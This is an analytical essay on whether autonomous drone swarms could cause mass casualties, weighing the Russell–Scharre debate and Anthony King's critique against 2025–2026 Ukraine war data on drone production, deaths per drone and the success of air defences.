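Scharre rated these assumptions from "questionable, at best" to "completely fanciful". He was most scornful of the one about defences, since the American government was already working on several ways to stop small drones, and he thought chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. But he conceded that terrorists could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons and that nobody could prevent this. His case therefore depends on the difference between what a terrorist group can make for itself and the thousands of well-made weapons in the film.

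Russell replied in January 2018 with Ariel Conn and the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark. Bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, reproduces their main points. They pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American drone for attacking people, was already in mass production and had a launcher that held several. They conceded that it needed a radio link and was not fully autonomous. Once it was, they expected one operator to launch thousands, and production to rise dramatically as a result. This answers the doubt about whether governments would build such weapons in quantity. Scharre had also doubted that governments would build them for mass killing, and to this the four replied only that someone could easily turn them on civilians.

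They compared the state of defences to that during the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. After 40,000 bomber sorties, they wrote, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5 per cent effective. This shows that a country can fail for months to find a defence it badly needs. But the Blitz killed roughly 40,000 civilians, or about one for each sortie, and each bomber carried far more explosive than a small drone. Russell could fairly answer that the bombs were not aimed at individuals, while his drones would seek people out. Even so, the Blitz shows that an almost unopposed attack can fall far short of mass destruction.

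They argued that autonomous micro-drones would probably cost terrorists less than AK-47 rifles and would be much cheaper to use, since nobody has to train, house or feed a soldier for each one. They put the Islamic State's 2015 budget at $2 billion, enough to buy millions of such weapons if the black market offered them. That is true only if the price is low. At $1,000 each, the group could buy two million by spending its whole budget.

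They answered Scharre's doubt about coordination by arguing that autonomy would supply it. A terrorist group that cannot field tens of thousands of soldiers might still launch tens of thousands of autonomous weapons. They called this scalability "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". That is too strong. Autonomy by definition means that nobody has to choose each target, but people may still have to build, move, charge and launch each drone, and how much work this takes depends on the hardware.

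Scharre's final article in the exchange, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), appeared in February and aimed to clarify the disagreements rather than continue the argument. He said that both sides agreed about what was technically feasible and differed largely about politics and how institutions respond to new technology. He noted that armed groups had just carried out the 13-drone attack in Syria and sent three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi oil tanker. He predicted larger attacks of this kind, with more autonomy and eventually real swarming, but thought it unlikely that such groups would reach a scale that deserved the name "weapons of mass destruction". Both sides now expected armed groups to use more and smarter drones, but disagreed about whether these groups would ever get enough of them to cause mass destruction.

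### How the predictions have held up

Both sides were partly right about mass production. Russia and Ukraine have built small attack drones in enormous numbers, as Russell and his co-authors expected governments to do, but for use against soldiers, vehicles and infrastructure, not as weapons of mass destruction. Production soared while nearly all the drones still had human pilots, because a piloted drone proved worth having even though it took one person's full attention. Russell and his co-authors had expected autonomy to come first and production to soar afterwards.

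There is less evidence on whether such weapons reach terrorists. Russell notes that the Turkish-made Kargu drones reached Libya despite a complete UN arms embargo. This shows that export rules can fail, but Turkey supported the side that used the drones, so it is not a case of terrorists obtaining weapons against a government's wishes.

Terrorists can coordinate drone attacks on a small scale. The Strategy Bridge's *The Strategic Implications of Non-State #WarBots* (2017) describes how the Islamic State flew tens of bombing missions a day in Iraq, reportedly with up to a dozen aircraft in the air at a time, and nearly stalled the offensive to retake Mosul. Russell says autonomy becomes necessary at tens of thousands of aircraft, about a thousand times as many. So far, the evidence on this point supports Scharre. Armies now spend heavily on defences against small drones, with mixed results.

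Events have supported Russell's view of the technology more than the Russian ambassador's. Nine years after the ambassador said it was 25 or 30 years away, Russian drones were searching for kinds of object over Zaporizhzhia. Scharre now also writes about autonomy with more alarm. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), he mentions a Ukrainian company's unverified claim that its Saker Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks, and calls full autonomy "a small technical step". But he is warning about armies in that article, and he does not withdraw what he said about terrorists.

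### How many drones one person can direct

The first premise, that more killing takes more people, is true of rifles and piloted drones but not of every conventional weapon. The firebombing of Tokyo took only about 300 bombers with roughly 3,000 men aboard. But the raid depended on a huge air force and aircraft industry, so only a powerful state could do it. The premise is most convincing for groups without an air force, and for killing chosen victims one by one.

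The second premise, that autonomy breaks the link between weapons and operators, is easier to test because the war in Ukraine provides several intermediate cases. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kallenborn illustrates the limits of human attention by comparing a drone operator with a security guard. The guard can watch 50 video feeds because almost nothing happens in an empty corridor, but in a battle, things move on every screen and the enemy is trying to hide.

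*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are now flown by a pilot through a fibre-optic cable, up from about a fifth. Kallenborn and other writers on autonomous weapons have often named jamming as a main reason armies will want autonomy, since a drone that chooses its own target needs no signal. The enemy cannot jam a cable either, so using one removes much of that reason.

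A shortage of people, however, gives Ukraine a reason to have each operator control more drones. In *One pilot, five bombers*, Mukhina (2026) reports that a Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group puts one operator in charge of a raid by five bomber drones, and that Ukraine is building more autonomy into its drones and ground robots to reduce the number of people they need. This is progress towards what Russell describes, but with five drones per person rather than thousands.

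The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) shows how such systems save labour. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans a route for each drone so that they do not collide. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click, and flies each by hand only in the last minutes. One battalion using this technology doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. By the definitions used here, these are drones en masse, since software plans their routes.

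How far this method scales depends on how long each drone needs a pilot. If a flight lasts thirty minutes and only the last three require a pilot, one person can bring in at most ten drones in half an hour, and only if they arrive one at a time. If all ten have to arrive together, the operation needs ten pilots again. Partial autonomy therefore helps a good deal with supply runs, but much less with a sudden, simultaneous attack like the one *Slaughterbots* depicts.

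Ukrainian forces have automated more of the work in some attacks. The newsletter *Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes small swarms under one human pilot, with people deciding in advance where the swarms may use lethal force. "You set the target and they do the rest," one Ukrainian officer said. The ten drones in the reported test near Bakhmut had no operator.

These cases support the second premise in principle. Once software makes the last decision, the number of drones in the air no longer depends on how many screens people can watch. But the largest of these cases involved only ten drones, and pilots still had to check what they had hit. An attacker who does not care about the results could skip that check, but an army usually needs it to decide whether to attack again.

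### The work that remains

Piloting is only one of the jobs that drones require. The total work can be written as

H = F + N × (c + s)

where H is the hours of work, N is the number of drones and F is the work that has to happen only once, such as writing the software. The letter c stands for the hours spent controlling each drone, and s for all other work on each drone, including building, moving and launching it. Full autonomy reduces c to zero. The total still grows in proportion to the number of drones unless s falls to nearly zero as well.

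Suppose, for illustration, that each drone takes one person ten minutes to unpack, check and set out. A hundred thousand drones would then take nearly 17,000 hours, or about a month's work for a hundred people. Piloting them all at once would take a hundred thousand people. Autonomy would therefore save an enormous amount of labour, and Russell is right that this matters. But his 2022 article describes one person wiping out a million people by typing a command, whereas the attack in this example would still need a hundred people to work for a month.

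Good measurements of this remaining work are scarce. Russell said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that he had heard a large military drone needs up to 15 people for launch, recovery, maintenance, monitoring, targeting and navigation. Autonomy would replace only some of them. A small drone that destroys itself on impact needs no recovery and little maintenance, so it should need far fewer people, but Russell did not say how many.

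Transport is harder than Russell's shipping container suggests. A standard 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each of a million drones would have about 67 cubic centimetres, the volume of a four-centimetre cube, with no space left for packaging or a way to get out. Real systems hold far fewer drones. StrategyPage's *American Drone Swarm* (2026) describes the BlitzBox, a container from the American company DZYNE that carries and launches up to about a hundred drones in its 40-foot version. A million of those drones would fill ten thousand containers. They are much bigger than Russell's imagined quadcopters, though, and a container that launches its own drones saves some of the handling work.

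Someone must also build the weapons, but they need not be the people who use them. Kallenborn says in the podcast that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack, had around a billion dollars in resources and still failed badly at making biological weapons. One member fell into a vat of what was meant to be botulinum toxin and came out unharmed. Russell replies that no company sells biological weapons, whereas several already sell autonomous ones. A group that buys finished drones leaves most of the labour to factory workers who aren't part of the plot, so it doesn't need to recruit many skilled people who will keep the plot secret. Russell's conclusion about small groups therefore depends heavily on someone else mass-producing the weapons first, as his emphasis on production implies.

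How much intelligence an attack needs depends on whom the attackers want to kill. They need very little to attack anyone in an area, but to kill particular people they need faces or addresses, which someone may already have collected for another reason. Breaking Defense notes that China obtained records on 22.1 million American federal employees, contractors and relatives from one data breach. Against military targets, the preparation can take more work than the attack itself. For Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields. Pilots flew the drones, and AI took over when the connection was lost. The software could help with the last part of the flight, but people still had to smuggle the drones across the border.

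The number of people who have to agree to a killing may matter more than the hours they work. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre recalls that soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on their own people, as some did when communist governments fell in eastern Europe. Autonomous weapons could remove this check on dictators. People would still design, build and launch the weapons, he says, but most of them would never face a victim. A dictator might need only a few hundred technicians willing to load and launch the weapons, instead of thousands of soldiers willing to shoot. This is the most plausible form of Russell's argument, because a dictator already has the factories, trucks and intelligence that a terrorist group lacks.

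### Anthony King's critique

Anthony King, a sociologist of war at the University of Exeter, thinks most of this debate starts from a mistaken view of war. In *Robot Wars*, King (2024) argues that writers on autonomous weapons overestimate what autonomous drone swarms can do, underestimate how much swarms depend on other weapons, and wrongly assume that autonomy will favour the attacker.

King developed the first point in *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare*, a 2025 article on British defence plans. He wrote that real autonomy is rare in combat and will remain so, and that even if autonomous swarms appear, they will need programmers and operators behind the front. In his book *AI, Automation, and War*, he also argues that armies use AI mainly to process data and that it will not replace commanders or combatants.

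Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, disagree with King about swarms, saying that Ukraine already uses them and that NATO must follow quickly. Their account and King's can both be true, because the swarms in use are small. Militarnyi complains in *Drone Swarms* (2026) that people routinely use the word even for large raids by Russian Shahed drones. King's description of the present was fair in 2025, but his forecast that autonomy will stay rare looks less likely to hold after the July 2026 reports of mass use of AI-guided Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia.

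His point about dependence is stronger. Drones cannot easily hold a town, and they work best alongside artillery, infantry and people who find the targets. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line, which is some evidence against him. But remotely controlled machines still need people to operate them, so this mostly shows that soldiers are moving away from the front. It is much weaker evidence that an army can do without them.

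The best reply to King is that he asks whether swarms can win battles against an army, while Russell asks whether drones could kill large numbers of unprotected people. Many of the cases King cites are battles for cities, such as Mosul and Sadr City. A group that wants to massacre civilians does not have to take and hold ground or supply troops there, so it can do without much of what King says drones depend on.

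The same distinction matters for King's third point, that autonomy may help defenders. *Swords and Shields*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, gives a reason to agree with him. Autonomous weapons are unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, and defenders can shape the ground on which they fight to confuse them. The article adds that cheaper wars may be easier to start, which would help attackers. Defenders can prepare a front line to confuse autonomous weapons, but they cannot prepare every street in a country. When Crowder suggested that friendly drones might fight off hostile ones, Russell answered that they would have to be in position almost everywhere.

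King's argument about dependence still applies to preparing a massacre, even if it does not apply to carrying one out. Someone has to obtain the drones, move them within range and launch them without being caught. A state can use its army and intelligence service for this, but a small group has neither, and the more drones it wants to use, the more people it has to trust.

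## How much harm large numbers of drones do

The argument about scale has mostly concerned whether anyone could launch a huge number of autonomous drones, rather than how many people those drones would kill. The war between Russia and Ukraine provides enough data for a rough estimate of the deaths. Both countries make drones by the million and launch thousands of long-range ones every month, and the United Nations counts civilian deaths in Ukraine. Nearly all of these drones have a human pilot or fly to a place that people chose beforehand, so the figures show the harm that large numbers of drones do without full autonomy.

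### A simple estimate

The number of deaths from a drone attack is

D = N × a × s × k

where N is the number of drones that the attacker launches and a is the share of them that reach the target area. The letter s stands for the share of those that survive the defences, and k for the average number of deaths per arriving drone.

Published values of N often include decoys meant to distract the defenders. They are also usually totals for a month or a year, which are of little use for estimating how many drones an attacker can launch at once. The second factor, a, accounts for engine failures, bad weather and drones that get lost. It is hard to separate from s, because a drone that crashes in a field may have broken down or lost its way because of jamming. The value of s also depends on N, since a large enough attack can use up the defenders' ammunition.

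The last factor, k, averages over the most variation. Later drones tend to kill fewer people than earlier ones because people take shelter after the first explosions. Two drones may also hit the same building. One large drone may kill a dozen people in a block of flats while the next hits an electrical substation and kills nobody, so the average is a poor guide to how many people any single drone will kill. For a small drone that chases one person, k can hardly be more than one.

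A million such drones would kill a million people only if a, s and k all equaled one. If each were a half, the attacker would need eight drones for every death.

### How many drones there are

Most drones in the war in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a camera on the nose. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones of all kinds a year and wants to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). *This Year Ukraine Has Made 8–9 Million FPV Drones* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026), a Ukrainian-language report from November, gives an estimate consistent with that total.

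These are claims from a country at war, but procurement figures point the same way. The Ukrainian defence ministry's purchasing agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, as Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026*. (That is a rise of about 270 per cent, and it measures deliveries to one agency, not production.)

Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, has said that Russian companies can make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, or nearly 5.5 million a year. This is a figure for capacity, so actual output may be lower. It comes from vg-news.ru's *The West Is Frightened by Russia's Output of 15,000 FPV Drones a Day*, a Russian-language article that relays Bloomberg and the newspaper Kommersant.

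Long-range attack drones are much scarcer. Russia relies on the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies to coordinates entered before launch and explodes there. Ukrainian military intelligence told NV that Russia makes about 10,000 long-range drones a month (*Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, 2026). That total includes about 4,000 jet-powered attack drones and 2,000 standard propeller-driven ones, as well as unarmed decoys and reconnaissance drones.

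Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Russia claims to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, or more than 500 a day. Either Ukraine's output has grown quickly since August, Ukraine drew on stocks, or the Russian count is too high or includes shorter-range drones.

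The United States was far behind in late 2025. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Reuters that November that the Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years. China probably has the largest capacity of the four to make small drones, though it publishes no total for attack drones. It makes most of the world's civilian drones, and parts and raw materials from China also go to Russia's factories (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, *A war of drones*, 2026).

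A basic FPV drone costs roughly $400 to $500 in Ukraine. That is cheap for a weapon but far above the $10 to which Russell thought an arms race might lower the price. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, announced in late 2025, aimed to pay about $5,000 for each small attack drone at first and $2,300 later.

Most estimates of the cost of a propeller-driven Shahed range from $20,000 to $70,000. Jet-powered ones probably cost more. Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). If Russia spent all of that on jet-powered drones at the present rate of 4,000 a month, each would cost $250,000. The real price should be lower, because the budget also covers other weapons and output may grow.

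### The largest attacks

The largest drone attacks of the war have come from Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry reported shooting down 1,336 drones on the night of 15–16 November 2026 and 1,441 the next night. The second figure is the highest in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, a tally by the private analyst Owl Insight (2026). The record before these two attacks was 1,254, on 29 October, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia, damages Crimea bridge*. The ministry publishes only the number of drones it says it destroyed, so if its figures are right, Ukraine launched more.

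The drone attack of 15–16 November killed very few people for its size. Moscow's mayor said about 600 of the drones were heading for the city. ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026) mentions at least nine people injured in Russia and no deaths. Russian authorities had little reason to hide civilian deaths, though they might have hidden military ones. Early reports can also miss people who die later.

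Russian attacks use fewer drones than Ukrainian attacks but kill more civilians. *Russian attacks kill at least 17, injure 67 across Ukraine* (Heins, 2026) reports that Russia launched 850 Shahed-type drones in a little over a day on 14 and 15 October. The death toll of at least 17 includes people killed by other weapons. Owl Insight counted 707 drones in Russia's largest overnight attack of November. CBS News' *At least 10 reported killed across Ukraine* (2026) reports that Russian attacks killed at least ten people on the night of 27–28 November, when Russia said it had shot down 1,246 Ukrainian drones.

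Even attacks with several hundred drones or more have usually killed between zero and a few dozen people. These attacks are terrible for the people under them, but they fall far short of mass destruction.

### From a hundred drones to a hundred thousand deaths

October 2026 can serve as a worked example because there are records of both the launches and the deaths. Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones and Ukrainian forces destroyed 4,859, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). The remaining 1,614 were 25 per cent of those launched, so a × s was at most 0.25.

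*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, attributes at least 177 civilian deaths that month to long-range weapons. If drones had caused all of them, k would be 0.11, or about one death for every nine drones that got through. Every hundred drones launched would then have killed an average of 2.7 people.

But the UN figure combines drones with missiles, which usually carry larger warheads. Air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat told Ukrainian television that Russia also fired about 150 ballistic missiles, 80 cruise and other air-launched missiles, and nearly 360 small cruise missiles in October. His drone total was higher, at more than 8,700 according to the news site 24 Kanal, probably because it includes decoys. The table shows how much these counting choices change the results.

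| Assumption | Deaths per 100 drones | Drones for 1,000 deaths | Drones for 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones caused all 177 deaths; decoys left out | 2.7 | 37,000 | 3.7 million |
| Drones caused all 177 deaths; decoys included | 2.0 | 49,000 | 4.9 million |
| Drones caused half the deaths; decoys left out | 1.4 | 73,000 | 7.3 million |

The third row's share is a guess, but the first row is the most lethal interpretation of the October figures. Even on that interpretation, Russia would need about six months' production of armed Shahed-type drones to kill 1,000 civilians, and about 50 years' production, or 3.7 million drones, to kill 100,000. At $20,000 to $70,000 each, 3.7 million drones would cost roughly $75 billion to $260 billion. NV reports that Russia has about 6,200 of these drones in reserve. If Russia launched all of them at once, they would kill about 170 people at October's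 rate of deaths per drone.

One aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima, and estimates of the deaths by the end of 1945 reach about 140,000. The firebombing of Tokyo killed 100,000 people, more than 300 per bomber.

Per ton of munitions, the Tokyo raid was also about a hundred times as deadly as Russia's drones in October 2026. The aircraft dropped about 1,700 tons of bombs and killed about 60 people per ton. A standard Shahed carries a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms, so Russia launched nearly two tonnes of explosive for each civilian death that month. Much of the difference came from the target, because the bombers set out to burn crowded districts of wooden houses where people had little protection. An estimate based on Ukraine in 2026 could therefore be badly wrong for a different target.

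### Why the estimate may be too low or too high

The October rate may be much too low for an attacker who wanted to kill as many civilians as possible. Owl Insight finds that most Russian targets in November's night attacks were energy, transport and other infrastructure, and that Ukraine mostly attacked industrial sites. The UN mission describes a sharp increase in Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy system in October. Ukrainian forces also intercepted most of the drones, and after more than four years of war, civilians know where their nearest shelter is. A city attacked without warning would have neither advantage on the first night.

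Deaths from Ukrainian drones support the point about targets. Russian authorities said that attacks in October killed at least 59 people inside Russia, a figure the UN mission could not verify. That is less than one death per hundred drones, even if Ukraine launched only half as many drones that month as Russia claims to have destroyed in November.

The UN count is also a minimum, because it includes only civilian deaths that the mission has verified. It excludes people who die because a power cut stops their heating or medical equipment. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026), a UN News report, puts the number of civilians killed by all weapons since February 2022 at almost 18,000.

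The rate could also be too high. Missiles caused some of the deaths. Russia has launch sites, trained planners and years of practice, which a terrorist group would lack. And k might not stay the same if an attacker used hundreds of times as many drones. For example, if they all went to one city, many would hit buildings that were already empty or in ruins.

The number of people near an explosion can matter more than the number of weapons. On 2 November 2026 several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where civilians had gathered for humanitarian aid. Ukrainian authorities put the deaths at 72, according to *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. The mission had so far confirmed that dozens of the dead were civilians. The bombs killed about 40 per cent as many people as long-range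 drones and missiles did in all of October.

The factors also change within months. Harasym and colleagues describe how Ukraine's interceptor drones gained the advantage in the spring, after Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May. Russia then switched to faster, jet-powered models, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and a larger share got through. An estimate of the death rate based on May would have been lower than one based on August, even for the same targets.

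### When operators hunt people

Most of this uncertainty comes from k, and long-range drones are a poor guide to k for a weapon that searches for people. Better evidence comes from Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine across the Dnipro river from Russian forces. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone operators had been deliberately attacking civilians in and around the city since July 2024, killing almost 150 people and injuring hundreds more along about 100 kilometres of the river.

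The operators could see their victims on live video. They followed people who were walking, cycling or driving, and dropped explosives on them or flew the drone into them. They also attacked ambulances. The Commission classed the killings as murder, a crime against humanity. In October 2025 it extended its findings to parts of two neighbouring regions, and by then it had counted about 200 dead and 2,000 injured. It also found that the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes, which it classed as the crime of forcible transfer.

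The people controlling these drones were watching their victims and could certainly tell that they were civilians. Kherson therefore shows that keeping a human in control does not by itself protect civilians. The attacks there also resemble, on a small scale, what Russell fears from weapons that can distinguish between people.

Yet almost 150 deaths in ten months is about 15 a month. Full autonomy would remove the need for pilots, but other limits on the number of deaths would remain. Most of Kherson's pre-war population had already left, and those who stayed learned to avoid open streets. Small explosive charges also injure far more people than they kill. The Commission counted about ten injured for each death, and across Ukraine in October 2026, short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380. Even a drone that finds and hits its target often fails to kill, so k for such weapons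 may be well below one.

It makes little sense to divide those 68 deaths by the number of short-range drones, because most of the drones were meant for soldiers and vehicles. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says Ukraine neutralised more than 43,000 tactical drones in October (*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*, 2026), but nobody has published how many Russia launched.

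In the Kherson region, the UN mission counted six civilians killed and 105 injured by all weapons in October 2026, fewer than in previous months. The mission suggests that a temporary local ceasefire across the river may be part of the reason. During the ceasefire, it recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, but mines still hurt people. Pilots can be ordered to stop, but mines already laid stay dangerous, and an autonomous drone would be more like a mine if nobody could call it back after launch.

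Drones are used mostly against soldiers. In March 2025 a Ukrainian member of parliament, Roman Kostenko, told the New York Times that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and other estimates from that year reach 80 per cent. These figures show that small drones can kill and wound on a very large scale over a long war, but not how many drones that takes.

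Two other Ukrainian figures give a crude estimate of how many drones each casualty takes. The government planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, and it claims that Russia lost more than 400,000 soldiers killed or wounded that year. If drones caused 70 per cent of those losses, the planned purchase comes to about 16 drones for each soldier killed or wounded by a drone. The true number could be quite different, since many drones attack vehicles, the loss figures come from one side, and other kinds of drone also kill. Soldiers are also harder to hit than unprepared civilians, because they dig in and carry jammers. But even skilled pilots seem to have needed many drones for each casualty.

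### Engineering limits and what has eased

Production used to be the most obvious limit on how much harm large numbers of drones could do. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke argued that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to kill a million people in the near term, because cost and limits on production left them unable to compete with existing weapons of mass destruction.

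The first half of that argument is much weaker now that one country at war can make around ten million drones a year. The half about cost holds up better, at least for long-range drones. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that leaked documents describe a carbon-fibre plant that could raise Russia's output of Shahed-type drones by 78 per cent by 2029. But that increase is small compared with the gap between thousands of drones and millions.

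Energy still limits how far drones can fly. A small electric drone can usually fly for less than half an hour and reach targets perhaps 10 or 20 kilometres away, and batteries have improved only gradually since 2020. Long-range drones burn fuel instead, which makes them larger and more expensive, and only tens of thousands of them exist. There are millions of small electric drones, but they can't reach a distant city unless someone transports them most of the way, so the production totals for the two types can't simply be added together.

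The same trade-off limits payload, since every gram of explosive is a gram that could have been battery or fuel. This limit has hardly eased, because it follows from the physics of flight. A small drone can kill a person or disable a vehicle, but it can do little to people inside a solid building. Glide bombs, which are much heavier, killed 92 civilians in October 2026, more than short-range drones did, even though Russia used far fewer bombs than drones.

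Launching large numbers of drones at once has become much easier for states. In the autumn of 2022, Russia launched Shaheds by the dozen. Four years later, both sides can send several hundred drones in a night, and Ukraine can send well over a thousand. But the smallest number in the table for 1,000 deaths is 37,000 drones, about 25 times the largest total that Russia has reported shooting down in one night. The number for 100,000 deaths is about 2,500 times that total. An attacker could spread the launches over months, but then people would have time to take shelter or leave.

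Image recognition has improved faster than anything except production. In 2020, good image recognition usually needed more computing power than a cheap drone could carry, but the Russian Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia ran it on small commercial computers. Darkness, fog, snow and smoke still degrade the picture, and software can't recognise people who are out of the camera's view. Better recognition would therefore help an attacker most against people outdoors in clear weather, and less against people indoors. Maas and colleagues warn that new military AI often works well only in narrow conditions, and that early failures may make armies more cautious about advanced uses such as complex swarms.

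There is less evidence of progress in coordination. The groups of communicating drones reported from Ukraine are small, and nothing suggests that the thousand or more drones in Ukraine's largest attacks adjusted their behaviour to one another. Those attacks probably used drones en masse, with people planning the routes. This was enough to attack refineries and power stations, which don't move. Against people, uncoordinated drones would duplicate one another's attacks, which would lower k. An attacker with enough drones could accept that waste, so a lack of coordination limits an attack's efficiency more than its size.

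## Defences against large drone attacks

In October 2026 Ukrainian forces stopped about three-quarters of the Shahed-type drones that Russia launched. If all the drones had got through and been as deadly as those that did, they would have killed about four times as many people. Stuart Russell's argument depends on defences failing against a large enough attack. In Ukraine, defences have sometimes improved faster than the attacks have grown, and sometimes more slowly.

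### Jamming, and why autonomy weakens it

A jammer drowns out a radio signal with noise. It uses no ammunition and can affect many drones at once, but it only works on drones that need a signal. A drone may need up to three kinds of signal: commands from its operator, satellite navigation, and messages from other drones in a swarm.

An autonomous weapon needs no commands after launch. Weaver (2017), in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, pointed out that this leaves no link between operator and drone to jam. A drone can also navigate without satellites by comparing the ground with stored images, as Russia's Molniya drones do. Defenders can then jam only the messages between drones in a swarm, and autonomous drones that do not coordinate send none.

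Drones that fly to preset coordinates have also become harder to jam. Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%* lists this among the reasons Ukraine stopped a smaller share of Russian drones during 2025. Russia also used decoys and learned where the defences were, while Ukraine lacked radars and trained crews.

Defenders can try to fool an autonomous weapon's software instead of interfering with its radio. Breaking Defense mentions that carefully applied reflective tape can trick some object-recognition algorithms. This might protect a vehicle, but defenders can't disguise everyone in a city.

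### Other defences and their limits

Guns are cheap to fire but have a short range. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a machine-gun crew near Kyiv whose bullets could not reach Russia's new jet-powered drones. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster drones can cut such a crew's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

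Missiles reach higher and further, but they are expensive and slow to make. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December that F-16 fighters shoot down 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine destroys, and that the air force has trouble getting enough missiles for the F-16s (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

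Interceptor drones are small, fast drones that chase and destroy other drones. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that they accounted for about 30 per cent of the Russian drones Ukraine destroyed by the end of last winter. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts their success rate at over 60 per cent. But Euromaidan Press also gives figures from Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's top general, of 6,300 interceptor flights in February 2026 and just over 1,500 drones destroyed, or about one success in four flights. The two rates may measure different things, since some flights never find a target. The fastest interceptors in wide use this autumn flew at 300 to 400 kilometres an hour, too slow to catch the jets.

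A laser costs almost nothing to fire, but it has to stay aimed at one drone at a time, and fog or smoke weakens the beam. High-power microwaves can damage the electronics of several drones at once. Unlike jamming, they would work against a fully autonomous drone, because they don't rely on disrupting its signals. But their range is short, and they can damage other electronics nearby. Neither weapon has played much part in Ukraine so far. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine credits October's interceptions to aircraft, missiles, mobile gun crews, drone operators and electronic warfare.

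Nets, fences and shelters work no matter how a drone finds its target. But nets and fences protect only what they cover, and people need a warning to reach a shelter and cannot stay there for weeks.

Defenders can also attack the launch sites. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argues in The Irish Times' *‘It’s not sustainable’* (2026) that this matters more than any method of interception, because "you cannot sit and play catch indefinitely". Such attacks work against a state with known bases and factories, but help little against a group that hides its drones until it uses them.

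### The record in Ukraine

Before these wars, analysts had to rely largely on simulations. In one of the best known, from 2012, Loc Pham and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School modelled eight drones attacking a destroyer and found that some would usually get through. Attacks are now far larger, and Ukraine often faces several hundred drones in a night.

The number of drones that get through matters more than the percentage that defenders stop.

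| Month | Launched | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2,600 | 97% | About 90 |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | About 80% | About 1,000 |
| March 2026 | 6,600 | 90% | About 670 |
| October 2026 | 6,473 | 75% | 1,614 |

During 2025, Ukraine's interception rate for Russian drones fell from 97 to about 80 per cent. Launches also doubled, so about eleven times as many drones got through. The rate then recovered as Ukraine built more interceptor drones, and fell again when Russia switched to jet-powered drones.

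The rows are not fully comparable, because March includes missiles and only October leaves out decoys. In December, about 2,000 of the 5,131 launches were decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). With decoys included, October's interception rate would be about 82 per cent, but the number not stopped would hardly change.

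Jet-powered drones caused most of the problem in October. The Armed Forces of Ukraine say they stopped 89 per cent of ordinary Shaheds that month but only 66 per cent of jet-powered ones. Together with the monthly totals, these rates imply that Russia launched about 4,000 jet-powered drones and that roughly 1,350 got through. In September, by President Zelensky's figures, Ukraine stopped 55 per cent of 2,730 jet-powered drones, so about 1,230 got through. More got through in October even though the interception rate had risen by 11 percentage points.

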